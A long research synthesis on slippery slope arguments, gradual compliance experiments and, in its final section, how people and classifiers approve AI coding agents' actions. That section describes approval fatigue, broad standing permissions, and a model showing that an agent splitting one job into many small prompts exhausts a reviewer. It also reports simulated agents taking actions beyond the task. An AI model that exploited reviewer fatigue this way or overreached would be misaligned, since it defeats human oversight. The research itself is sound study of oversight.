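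Researchers have since mostly studied who believes slippery slope arguments. In *And the Next Thing You Know*, Anderson et al. (2025) found that conservatives rated such arguments as more logical than liberals did, across 15 studies that included samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. This finding does not show whether the predicted slides happen. Anderson et al. also discuss "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas such as "abuse", which has come to include neglect and emotional harm. Some researchers expect liberals to be more prone to concept creep. If they are right, the people who most readily widen categories may differ from those who most fear such widening by others.

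The philosopher David Enoch argues that using slippery slope arguments is itself a slippery slope. He thinks people are so bad at telling good ones from bad ones that using the good ones will spread the bad, so it is better to use none. *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (Corner and Hahn, 2007) examines this argument, and the 2006 experiments give some reason to doubt it. Students in those experiments found slippery slope arguments more convincing when the feared outcome was more likely and when it was worse, which are the two things that should matter.

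### One careful chooser

So far, every slide in this section has needed an earlier decision that somebody treats as a guide. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a slide that doesn't need one. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out the settings and compare them. He then either stays where he is or receives $10,000 for moving up one setting, and he can never move back down.

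Suppose he is at 300. Setting 301 feels the same and brings another $10,000, so moving up seems the obvious choice. The same reasoning applies at every later setting. If he always follows it, he ends up with $10 million and in such agony that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

The self-torturer has not overlooked anything, because he can try setting 1,000 before he accepts any payment, unlike a homeowner who learns of a further expense only after paying a builder. His preferences also stay the same throughout. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle like the one in the town council's votes. The puzzle is that these preferences are inconsistent even though each one looks reasonable.

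Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he compares the self-torturer to people who enjoy one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette or one more idle moment. No single one makes a noticeable difference, but together they can ruin someone's looks, health or life.

Quinn's own solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The self-torturer might try out the settings, decide that $150,000 is worth the discomfort of setting 15, and stop there. But when he reaches 15 he will still prefer 16, and under the usual theory of rational choice he should take what he prefers. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers an approach that depends on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. One possible answer is that people should revise a plan only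 if they learn something they had not taken into account. At 15 the self-torturer learns nothing new, because he always knew he would prefer 16. But he originally had no strong reason to choose 15 over 16, so moving the stopping point by one setting seems harmless, and so does moving it again. The plan works only if he refuses to reconsider it even when reconsidering it once would do no harm.

Another reply is that his preferences are mistaken. Suppose the pain at 1,000 is as bad for him as losing $20 million. If that harm is the sum of what the individual steps add, the average step does $20,000 of harm and pays only $10,000. So at least one step must do more harm than its payment makes up for, even if he cannot feel which. A defender of Quinn can object that pain is how something feels, so two settings that feel the same are equally painful. But 300 and 301 might feel the same when compared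 directly, while only 301 feels worse than 290. That would be evidence of a small real difference, which his weekly tests could reveal. The reply is persuasive if small differences in pain add up in this way, though it does not tell him exactly where to stop.

Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that moving up always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he therefore ought to move up every time. One way to defend both claims is to judge whole courses of action instead of single choices. Stopping at 15 gives him a better life than going on to 1,000, even though 16 is better than 15.

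*What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), a report of a talk published in the student newspaper The Varsity, covers joint work by the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who appeal to vague projects. The self-torturer wants more money, but he also wants a life without much pain, and no single setting marks the end of such a life. A writer who wants to finish a novel is in the same position. She does not have to work on any particular afternoon, because no single afternoon off prevents her from finishing, but if she takes every afternoon off, she will never finish and will fail by her own standards. Likewise, the self-torturer may move up at many points but must not move up at all of them. This explains why stopping can be rational even though no setting is uniquely right. It does not help him choose a setting, so in practice he still needs a plan like Quinn's.

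### The three objections again

According to the automaton objection, people can just refuse B when it comes up. Precedent leaves them free to refuse, and half of Corner's students did so in the repeated test. But refusing is harder when the professor owes a student an explanation or a judge risks seeming arbitrary. The objection is strongest when one person decides alone and can announce a limit and remember the reason for it, and it is much weaker when other people will interpret the first decision. The self-torturer is also free to refuse at every step, but that freedom is little use to someone who sees no reason to refuse any particular step.

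According to the imputation objection, a rational person would count the eventual harm against the first step. A self-torturer who expects to accept every later offer should treat the first one as a choice between 0 and 1,000, and turn it down. He then avoids the agony but also misses the $150,000 he could have had for mild discomfort. If he cannot stop partway, foresight leads him to accept too little instead of too much. Foresight is harder with precedents. Rizzo and Whitman note that the later decision follows because people cannot find a relevant difference between the cases, and nobody can be sure in advance which differences they will fail to find.

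The presentism objection, that people who later choose B may be right to do so, is the hardest to answer. It applies to attitude-altering slopes, since people who come to accept B may have learned something, but not to the self-torturer, who at setting 1,000 would choose 0 by the same preferences he had at the start. Volokh's account suggests a partial test, which is to ask why people now support B. If they have watched A work well and B would work in the same way, they have evidence for B. If they support B only because A is the law, they have gained little evidence, particularly if they have forgotten the reasons that limited A.

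### What makes a line hard to hold

Sorites with precedent requires a standard without a clear boundary and deciders who feel obliged to justify treating a new case differently from an earlier one. The cases must arrive close together, and the deciders must compare each one with the latest precedent instead of the original standard. An early refusal in a similar case makes the slide less likely. A defender facing a rival can protect itself by counting the rival's steps, but remembering past decisions does not protect these deciders in the same way, because those decisions are their reason for allowing the next case. A record helps only if it also preserves the original standard and the reasons for it.

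An attitude-altering slope requires people who have weak opinions of their own, trust whoever made the first decision, and see the justification for that decision as broad enough to cover the next one.

A person deciding alone can slide down a slippery slope without any precedent if each step brings a definite gain and an imperceptible harm, they cannot go back, and they have no stopping point that they will keep to.

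The claim that agreeing to something small makes a person more willing to agree to something large is separate from these conditions, and psychologists have tested it directly.

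## Do people accept gradually what they would refuse at once?

Several things could lead people to accept by degrees what they would refuse outright. They may not notice a gradual change. They may notice it but let it pass because each step seems too minor to fight over. Or agreeing to one step may make them more willing to agree to the next. The evidence for these explanations varies widely in quality.

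### Why people let small changes pass

Volokh introduces the "small change tolerance" slippery slope with the popular story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in cold water that is slowly heated. He admits that real frogs may not behave this way. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, an instalment of his 2003 article, he asks readers to imagine that a legislator proposes to ban .50-caliber rifles. Few people own one, the law already bans some other guns, and nobody expects this ban to have much effect on crime or gun rights. Most people would not care much, even if they were mildly against it.

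That reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a voter would lose 1 from each of 20 small laws, and studying a proposal well enough to oppose it takes effort worth 3. Studying all 20 would take effort worth 60 and save at most 20, so the voter is right to ignore each one when it comes up. The effort would be worthwhile if, by studying a single proposal, the voter learned that 19 more were on the way and gained a good chance of stopping them, but the voter cannot know this in advance. The voter is avoiding the effort of studying the laws, whereas Schelling's defender ignores a border incident to avoid a fight.

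People who don't study a question often follow institutions they trust, such as a newspaper or a party, so small changes pass more easily when those institutions support them. Indifference also helps the side whose supporters are more committed. Volokh gives the example of a state where opponents of abortion are better organised than defenders of abortion rights. The opponents might win a series of small restrictions because most people on the other side don't care enough about any one of them.

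News coverage can make this worse. Journalists prefer a new controversy to the sixth or seventh step of an old one, so the public may hear least about a series of steps when their total effect is largest. Legislators also have limited time, and one busy with the budget and school reform may go along with colleagues on rifles.

Objecting to small things can also be embarrassing. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, Volokh describes a neighbour who gives time and money to a campaign about the rifle ban and chooses candidates by their views on it. Anyone who doesn't expect the ban to lead to broader laws may find this a bit extreme, and people who like to think of themselves as moderate won't want to seem extreme too. Small changes can then get through if only their opponents mind seeming rigid. Compromise has a similar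 effect, because legislators and judges concede minor points more readily when they want something in return.

Unlike an attitude-altering slope, this doesn't require people to change their minds about the next step. It doesn't depend on fatigue either, since people may pay as little attention to the first small change as to the fiftieth.

Small steps can also provoke more resistance than a single large one. If some voters oppose every tax increase, however small, a government that wants to raise a rate from 20% to 40% may do better with one big fight than with ten fights over two percentage points each. People may also resist a small change because they fear a slippery slope. Volokh therefore claims only that a series of small changes sometimes meets less total opposition than one large change, and he calls this mechanism plausible but far from certain.

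### Approving exaggerated estimates

The best-known experiments on this question have not held up, but they are still relevant because they tested people in the role of approver, and their design shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of gradual change. For the first of four studies in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) recruited 76 people, mostly students. Participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the money inside. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

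The jars always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups then saw the same estimates through round 16.

Gino and Bazerman gave the approvers a conflict of interest like that of an auditor whose client pays the bill. Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. But there was a 10% chance that a computer would check the estimate, and they were then fined $5 if they had approved one that was off by more than 10%. Approving a $14 estimate that was off by that much earned 56 cents, against an expected fine of 50 cents. People who cared only about their average earnings would have approved it every time, for an average gain of about 6 cents.

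In the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the abrupt group 24%. The later studies changed how approvers earned money and found a similar gap each time.

| Study | Participants | What approvers earned | Approvals, gradual | Approvals, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of approved estimates, with a possible fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | Same as Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
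| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same as Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

People approved estimates less often when they gained nothing by being lenient, and least often when they earned money for being right. Even then, the gradual group approved more of the inflated estimates. Gino and Bazerman concluded that self-interest could not explain the whole difference, and that it arose partly because people failed to notice the gradual change.

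In Study 2, participants stopped approving estimates after round 12 and made their own, earning money when they came within 10% of the true amount in the jar. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the rising estimates had apparently changed what people thought the jars held. But an estimate of $14 is within 10% of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73. Many of those who approved $14 therefore probably did not believe it, which suggests they noticed the exaggeration and tolerated it.

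Study 3 looked for less direct signs. The gradual group took an average of 5.6 seconds to decide, and the abrupt group 7.4. Participants also completed 12 word fragments, such as "CH" followed by three blanks, which could become "cheat" or "chime". The abrupt group produced an average of 1.34 words related to unethical behaviour, and the gradual group 0.96. Gino and Bazerman took this as evidence that gradual change kept people from thinking about ethics. A simpler reading is that a sudden jump of $4 surprised the abrupt group, slowed them down and made them think of cheating. If so, the results don't show that the gradual group failed to notice the slow rise.

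Even if the numbers were reliable, the comparison would have a serious flaw. The abrupt group saw ten accurate estimates before the jump, which gave it plenty of chances to learn what $10 in pennies looks like. The gradual group saw estimates that were more than 10% too high from the fourth round onwards, so it had fewer accurate estimates to learn from.

Repeated exposure to inflated estimates may make people more likely to approve them, even without a gradual rise. In Study 1, the abrupt group approved only 3% of estimates in round 11 but 37% in round 16, although the estimates stayed at $14. If the jump had come in round 4, that group might have caught up with the gradual one by the end. A third group with an early jump would have shown whether people responded to the gradual rise or just to many rounds of inflated estimates.

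### The failed replication

In February 2025 Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper, writing that he had lost faith in its claims. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study and that it "did not confirm the results of the original paper". His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators describe the origins of the data in their joint papers. The statement gives no sample size or approval rates, so it's unclear whether the effect disappeared or was only much smaller.

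*Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in FORRT's database of replication attempts, also lists one failed replication of the paper and no successful ones. That failure may be from the same project, so it should not count as a second one.

The original results are also hard to check. Bazerman reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had access to the raw data and lacked what he would need to reproduce the published figures. The Atlantic reported in 2024 that a Harvard investigation had found that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four other papers. She denies this.

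The close agreement among the four studies offers little reassurance because they share a design, a source of data and a failed replication. People may still approve gradually what they would reject at once, but these experiments are no longer a good reason to think so.

### Auditors who did not react

Auditors are better test subjects than students looking at jars, because their job is to detect exaggerated figures. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies. The first examined whether financial executives would misreport earnings, and varied whether a minor rule violation came first and whether the chief financial officer set a good or bad example. In the second, auditors evaluated the executives' decisions under the same conditions.

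The auditors did not think fraud was more likely when a minor violation had come first, but they did when the chief financial officer set a negative tone. Yet the executives in the first study were willing to misreport when the chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, whether or not a minor violation had come first. The auditors seem to have associated fraud with the wrong kind of tone.

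This result counts against the idea that a small violation makes auditors more willing to accept a larger one. It is not entirely reassuring, since an earlier violation might reasonably have made them more suspicious. The test was also limited, because the minor violation was harmless to investors and concerned marketing items, while the later decision concerned the company's accounts. Auditors might respond differently if they saw the same figure stretched a little further every year.

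### Sliding into one's own misconduct

Research on people's own dishonesty gives more support to the slippery slope, though it doesn't show how people judge someone else's requests. Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian published four experiments in 2015. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one in which 73 college students solved three rounds of math problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. The researchers later used hidden codes on the worksheets and answer sheets to find out who had cheated.

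The students belonged to one of three groups, which earned different amounts for each correct answer.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | Nothing | Nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the others. Welsh and colleagues explain this by "moral disengagement", which means making excuses that let people break their own standards without feeling bad. A student can easily excuse taking an extra 25 cents and then reuse that excuse when more money is at stake.

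The constant group makes this a better design than the one with the jars. Its members could also cheat for money in every round, so practice at cheating cannot by itself explain why the gradual group cheated more. The temptation apparently had to start small. But 73 students in three groups is only about 24 per group, so a few determined cheats could make a large difference. In another of the experiments, Welsh and colleagues prevented the cheating by getting people to think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand, which suggests that the slope, if it is real, is not very hard to interrupt.

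*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) gives some support to Welsh's result. In six experiments, repeated dishonesty could turn into continuous dishonesty, and gradual change made this more likely. Reminding people that they were acting in their own interest made it less likely. This fits the idea that people slide into dishonesty by not thinking much about what they are doing.

Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite pattern with bribery. Participants competed for a contract in a game where they could bribe an official to gain an advantage. Some could offer a large bribe straight away, while others worked up to it from a smaller one. In all four studies, people were more likely to bribe when the opportunity was sudden than when it came at the end of a gradual process, according to PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017). Köbis and colleagues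 concluded that people "may instead jump into severe corruption over a steep cliff" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*).

Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Someone who jumps straight to a large bribe has to overcome their conscience only once, while someone who gets there gradually has to do so at each step and could stop at any of them. The smaller bribe may also satisfy some people who would have offered the large one if it had been the only option. In Welsh's experiment, by contrast, the students did not choose how fast the temptation grew, and taking a little in the first round did not reduce what they could take later. Bribery also has an obvious victim, the competitor who loses the contract, which may make the first step harder to excuse.

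These explanations are guesses, and neither set of experiments tests them. But together the results are enough to reject a general rule that people do wrong more readily in small steps. The effects in both sets of experiments may also look larger than they are, if journals preferred to publish striking results. Gerlach and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on dishonesty in 2019 and found signs of such selective publication for almost every way of measuring dishonest behaviour.

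### The foot in the door

In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who have received a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. This differs from small change tolerance because the larger request does not have to look small, and people may consider it carefully before agreeing.

Freedman and Fraser described the effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list their household products. Of the women who had received no earlier call, 22% agreed. Among women the researchers had asked a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed. When the earlier call introduced the organisation but asked for nothing, 28% agreed, so familiarity alone does not explain the increase.

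In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom another researcher had asked two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Asking people first to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to nearly half, even though the petition concerned a different subject and a different person made the second request. People were therefore not simply continuing an earlier commitment or doing another favour for an acquaintance. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had helped once began to see themselves as the sort of person who helps.

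Experiments of this kind have to count everyone who receives the first request, including those who refuse it. People who agree to display a small sign were probably already more obliging, so comparing only them with everyone else would make the first request seem to work even if it changed nobody.

Later research found a much smaller effect. In 1983 Beaman and colleagues combined the first fifteen years of experiments and concluded that the effect was real but weak, and that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. Meta-analyses from the 1980s put the average correlation between receiving a small request and agreeing to the large one at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If about half of all participants agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.15 means that making a small request first raises agreement from about 42% to 57%. The equivalent correlation in the experiment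 with the two driving signs was about 0.6.

An average can also hide opposing effects. In a 1999 review, Burger argued that a first request sets off several processes at once. People are more likely to agree to a second request if they actually carry out the first, if someone tells them that they have been helpful, or if the second request continues the first. But they may resent being asked again. In an experiment by Burger, Chartrand and Pinckert, people who received a second request from the same person immediately after the first were less likely to agree to it than people who received only the second. When the second request came after a delay or from a different person, having received the first made people more likely to agree.

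Starting with a large request can work too. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students to chaperone a group of young offenders on a trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to volunteer weekly for two years, which everyone refused, and 50% of those students then agreed to the zoo trip. Genschow and colleagues replicated this "door-in-the-face" experiment in 2021. People evidently respond to the requester's concession as well as to their own earlier agreement, so starting small is not always the best way to get someone to agree.

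Foot-in-the-door experiments are also limited as evidence about salami tactics. Most involve two requests rather than a long series, and the requests are usually for a good cause. The experiments measure whether people agree to a large request after a small one, but a salami tactician may never make a large request. And they don't show that people regret the outcome, since a homeowner who agrees to the ugly sign may be happy to have it.

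### Unnoticed, tolerated or agreed to

The claim that people do not notice gradual change has lost its main experimental support, at least where one person approves what another does, though it may still be true of some changes. Gino and Bazerman cite research by Simons showing that people often miss gradual changes to a picture in front of them. Nothing signals that a slowly changing picture has changed, whereas one person has to make a request and another has to answer it. The person who answers will usually notice each step, and is more likely to lose track of the total.

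There are better reasons to believe that people notice small steps but tolerate them, though most come from Volokh's analysis of incentives. People have limited time, small objections can look petty, and trusted institutions often seem to be handling the matter. Some psychological evidence also supports this view. In an online experiment with about 1,000 people, participants judged wrongdoings less unethical if they had already read about them. Repetition may therefore soften people's judgment even when nothing is hidden and the wrongdoing does not gradually worsen. However, the auditors did not become more lenient after a small violation, and the voters who oppose every tax increase show that some people find small steps alarming.

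The claim that agreeing once makes agreeing again more likely has the best experimental support of the three. But the effect is modest, and it can reverse when the same person asks again too soon. It is too weak to lead many people from a harmless first request to something they strongly oppose, though it could still sway some who were already close to agreeing.

Gradualness alone is therefore a poor predictor of what people will accept. To test whether it matters in a particular case, an experiment would have to compare people who receive a series of small requests with people who receive the whole package at once, and count how many in each group accept the full total. The number of requests, the information available and the time spent would have to be the same wherever possible. Neither the jar experiments nor the foot-in-the-door experiments make that comparison.

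### When small steps are more likely to pass

Small change tolerance requires each step to seem too minor to be worth the effort of examining or opposing. That effort must not shrink in proportion to the step, and the people deciding must not already be tracking the cumulative change. They are more likely to accept a step if its supporters care more than its opponents, and if trusted institutions support it or stay silent. The mechanism fails if people treat even a tiny step as a warning, or if someone responsible for tracking the cumulative change tells them about it.

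The foot-in-the-door technique requires a first request that people agree to, and preferably carry out, followed by a larger one that seems consistent with it. People are less likely to resent the second request if it comes after a pause or from someone else. Rapid, repeated requests from the same source work poorly, though they may wear down a person's attention.

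## How people approve the actions of AI agents

In the foot-in-the-door experiments, requests made in quick succession by the same person worked poorly. The overseer of an AI agent may answer dozens of requests from it in an hour, yet usually approves them. One difference is that the overseer assigned the task and wants it finished, so each refusal delays their own work.

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software, because programmers were the first to use agents widely.

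### What an overseer can do

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a typical example. Its documentation shows the approval prompt for a command that runs a project's tests. The prompt gives a short description, the exact command and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to automatic mode; and no.

Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a standing permission. For a command, Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. An asterisk in the rule stands for any text, so where it appears determines how much the rule covers. In Git, a program that tracks versions of a project, the rule "git log *" only lets the agent view the project's history, while "git *" allows every Git command, including those that delete work.

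The overseer can also choose a mode for the whole session. The table summarises four that Anthropic describes.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking the overseer | Who checks other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files and runs read-only commands | The overseer |
| Accept edits | Also changes files in the project folder | The overseer |
| Auto | Most actions | A second AI model, the classifier |
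| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Nobody |

The overseer can interrupt the agent's work in every mode. Refusing a prompt prevents the action, but an interruption may come too late to stop it. Full auto-approval therefore puts the overseer in a position closer to that of a state facing a fait accompli.

The number of approvals and their scope can grow separately. Approving the same test command 300 times allows only 300 test runs, while a person who approves it once, then chooses "don't ask again", then switches to auto mode has given three answers that each cover more than the last. Many single approvals can still add up to something large if the actions build on one another.

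### More experience, fewer questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

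Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on the study, was more sceptical and stressed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

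The reasons for interrupting give Anthropic's interpretation only limited support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These users were paying attention, but mostly to whether the agent was useful. Few of the common reasons suggest they were looking for the harmful actions that manual approval is meant to catch.

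The figures also compare different people. Everyone in the sample had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings.

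Fewer interventions do not always mean worse oversight, because a better agent can need less correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But among outside customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to supervise.

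A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An instruction from a novice in the subject led to about five actions, while an instruction from an expert led to about twelve. Experts' sessions were also verified as successful more than twice as often as novices'. Delegating more therefore doesn't imply that a user knows less about the subject, although a successful session can still include actions that the user would have refused.

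Researchers can't choose between the two readings without knowing what share of harmful actions new and experienced users stop, which neither study measured. The product has also changed since February, when new users checked each action unless they decided to stop. Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor now normally start in auto mode, so most new users would have to decide to check each action.

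### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts, and alongside this figure it mentions "approval fatigue", in which people pay less attention after answering many prompts. But the figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and an attentive overseer would approve them too.

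*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%. The products and requests differ, but this reviewer, a program that cannot get tired, approved an even larger share than users of Anthropic's Claude Code did.

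A better test is how many unwanted requests people approve. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to answer a prompt for every action approved these seven actions 40% of the time. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time.

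Fatigue can hardly explain this, since these people spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, although they saw only 11 prompts on average. Counting the actions that their rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of the overreaching actions went through. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan did not test that explanation. Some members of this group also joined later, without random assignment. Nothing real was at stake, and some participants may have approved an action that nobody had asked for because they liked it.

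Programmers also approve many requests without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Careful code review does not make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

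Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less closely, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's favourable reading, but 57% of the developers said they watched their agents work and intervened when necessary, which is also a form of oversight. Knowing the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful, since 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

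### Tired, rushed or satisfied

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though a single survey cannot confirm that they had.

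One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after the agent kept "asking for similar permissions". Another approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. In the survey, 32% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

A user may check actions less carefully because the agent has produced 50 good results, or because the user is tired or in a hurry. Only the first reason reflects something learned about the agent, but the user clicks the same button in each case. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Some researchers have proposed systems that predict a user's decisions from earlier ones, and such a system could treat a tired user's careless approvals as a rule for future decisions.

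The practitioners volunteered through professional contacts and social media and described their own behaviour, so the percentages are rough. People probably underestimate how careless they have become. But the practitioners reported selective attention rather than a general loss of it. About 77% said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they looked harder at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it means familiar, low-risk actions get the least scrutiny, even when they combine into something harmful.

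### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people's attention is limited, asking them to approve more actions could make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen because they are hard to judge.

Three reviewers sorted the actions into safe, needing approval and forbidden. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If two reviewers would agree on 40% of actions by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agree on about 71%. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe.

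Turan had a language model play these reviewers as three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The result shows that different attitudes to risk lead to different answers on hard cases, but not how often human overseers disagree.

The reviewer's fatigue is also an assumption. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. A guard program decides which actions to send to the reviewer and lets the rest through. It lets dangerous actions through if it sends too few, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is already exhausted when the dangerous ones arrive.

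| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A middle share does best largely because reviewers are assumed to tire, and the exact numbers depend on how fast they do. The model also leaves out rest. Still, it shows how small steps could favour the agent, since a prompt uses the same amount of attention however small the action is. In the model, a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews is fully reliable if a job needs 20 prompts. If the agent splits the same job into 60 prompts, the reviewer has only a 30% chance of catching a problem in the last one. Nobody has yet measured how reliability changes with the number of reviews in people who oversee agents.

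### From repeated approval to wider permission

Fatigue does more lasting harm if people escape it by granting wider permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 agent users before an experiment and found that 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved actions that ran under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 of the reports, prompts did not make the effects of a command clear, which suggests that reading more carefully would not always have helped. Incident reports leave out the sessions that went well, so they cannot show how risky automatic approval is.

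Standing permissions can be very broad. In OpenAI's internal data, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had set up similarly broad rules for convenience. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the rules it classifies as most dangerous.

In these cases, the overseer gives up checking, so permission widens in one jump from a single command to almost anything, rather than through a series of slightly larger requests. The steady rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users looks more like gradual widening, but it could also come from single jumps. If 100 people each switch from manual approval to full auto-approval at a different time, the average rises steadily even though each person changes only once.

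OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026 about 26% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. These users chose the size of the task themselves, and the figure does not show whether they had started with smaller requests.

The practitioners' reports of declining care are evidence of fatigue or habit, and the broad rules are evidence of wide permissions. Neither shows that approving one request makes an overseer more willing to approve a larger one. To test that, researchers would have to follow individual overseers over time and record the scope of each permission they grant, in order.

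### When a classifier does the approving

Claude Code's auto mode avoids human fatigue by leaving most approvals to a classifier. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. For other actions, a fast filter that leans towards blocking allows or flags each one, and the model reasons more carefully about those it flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user.

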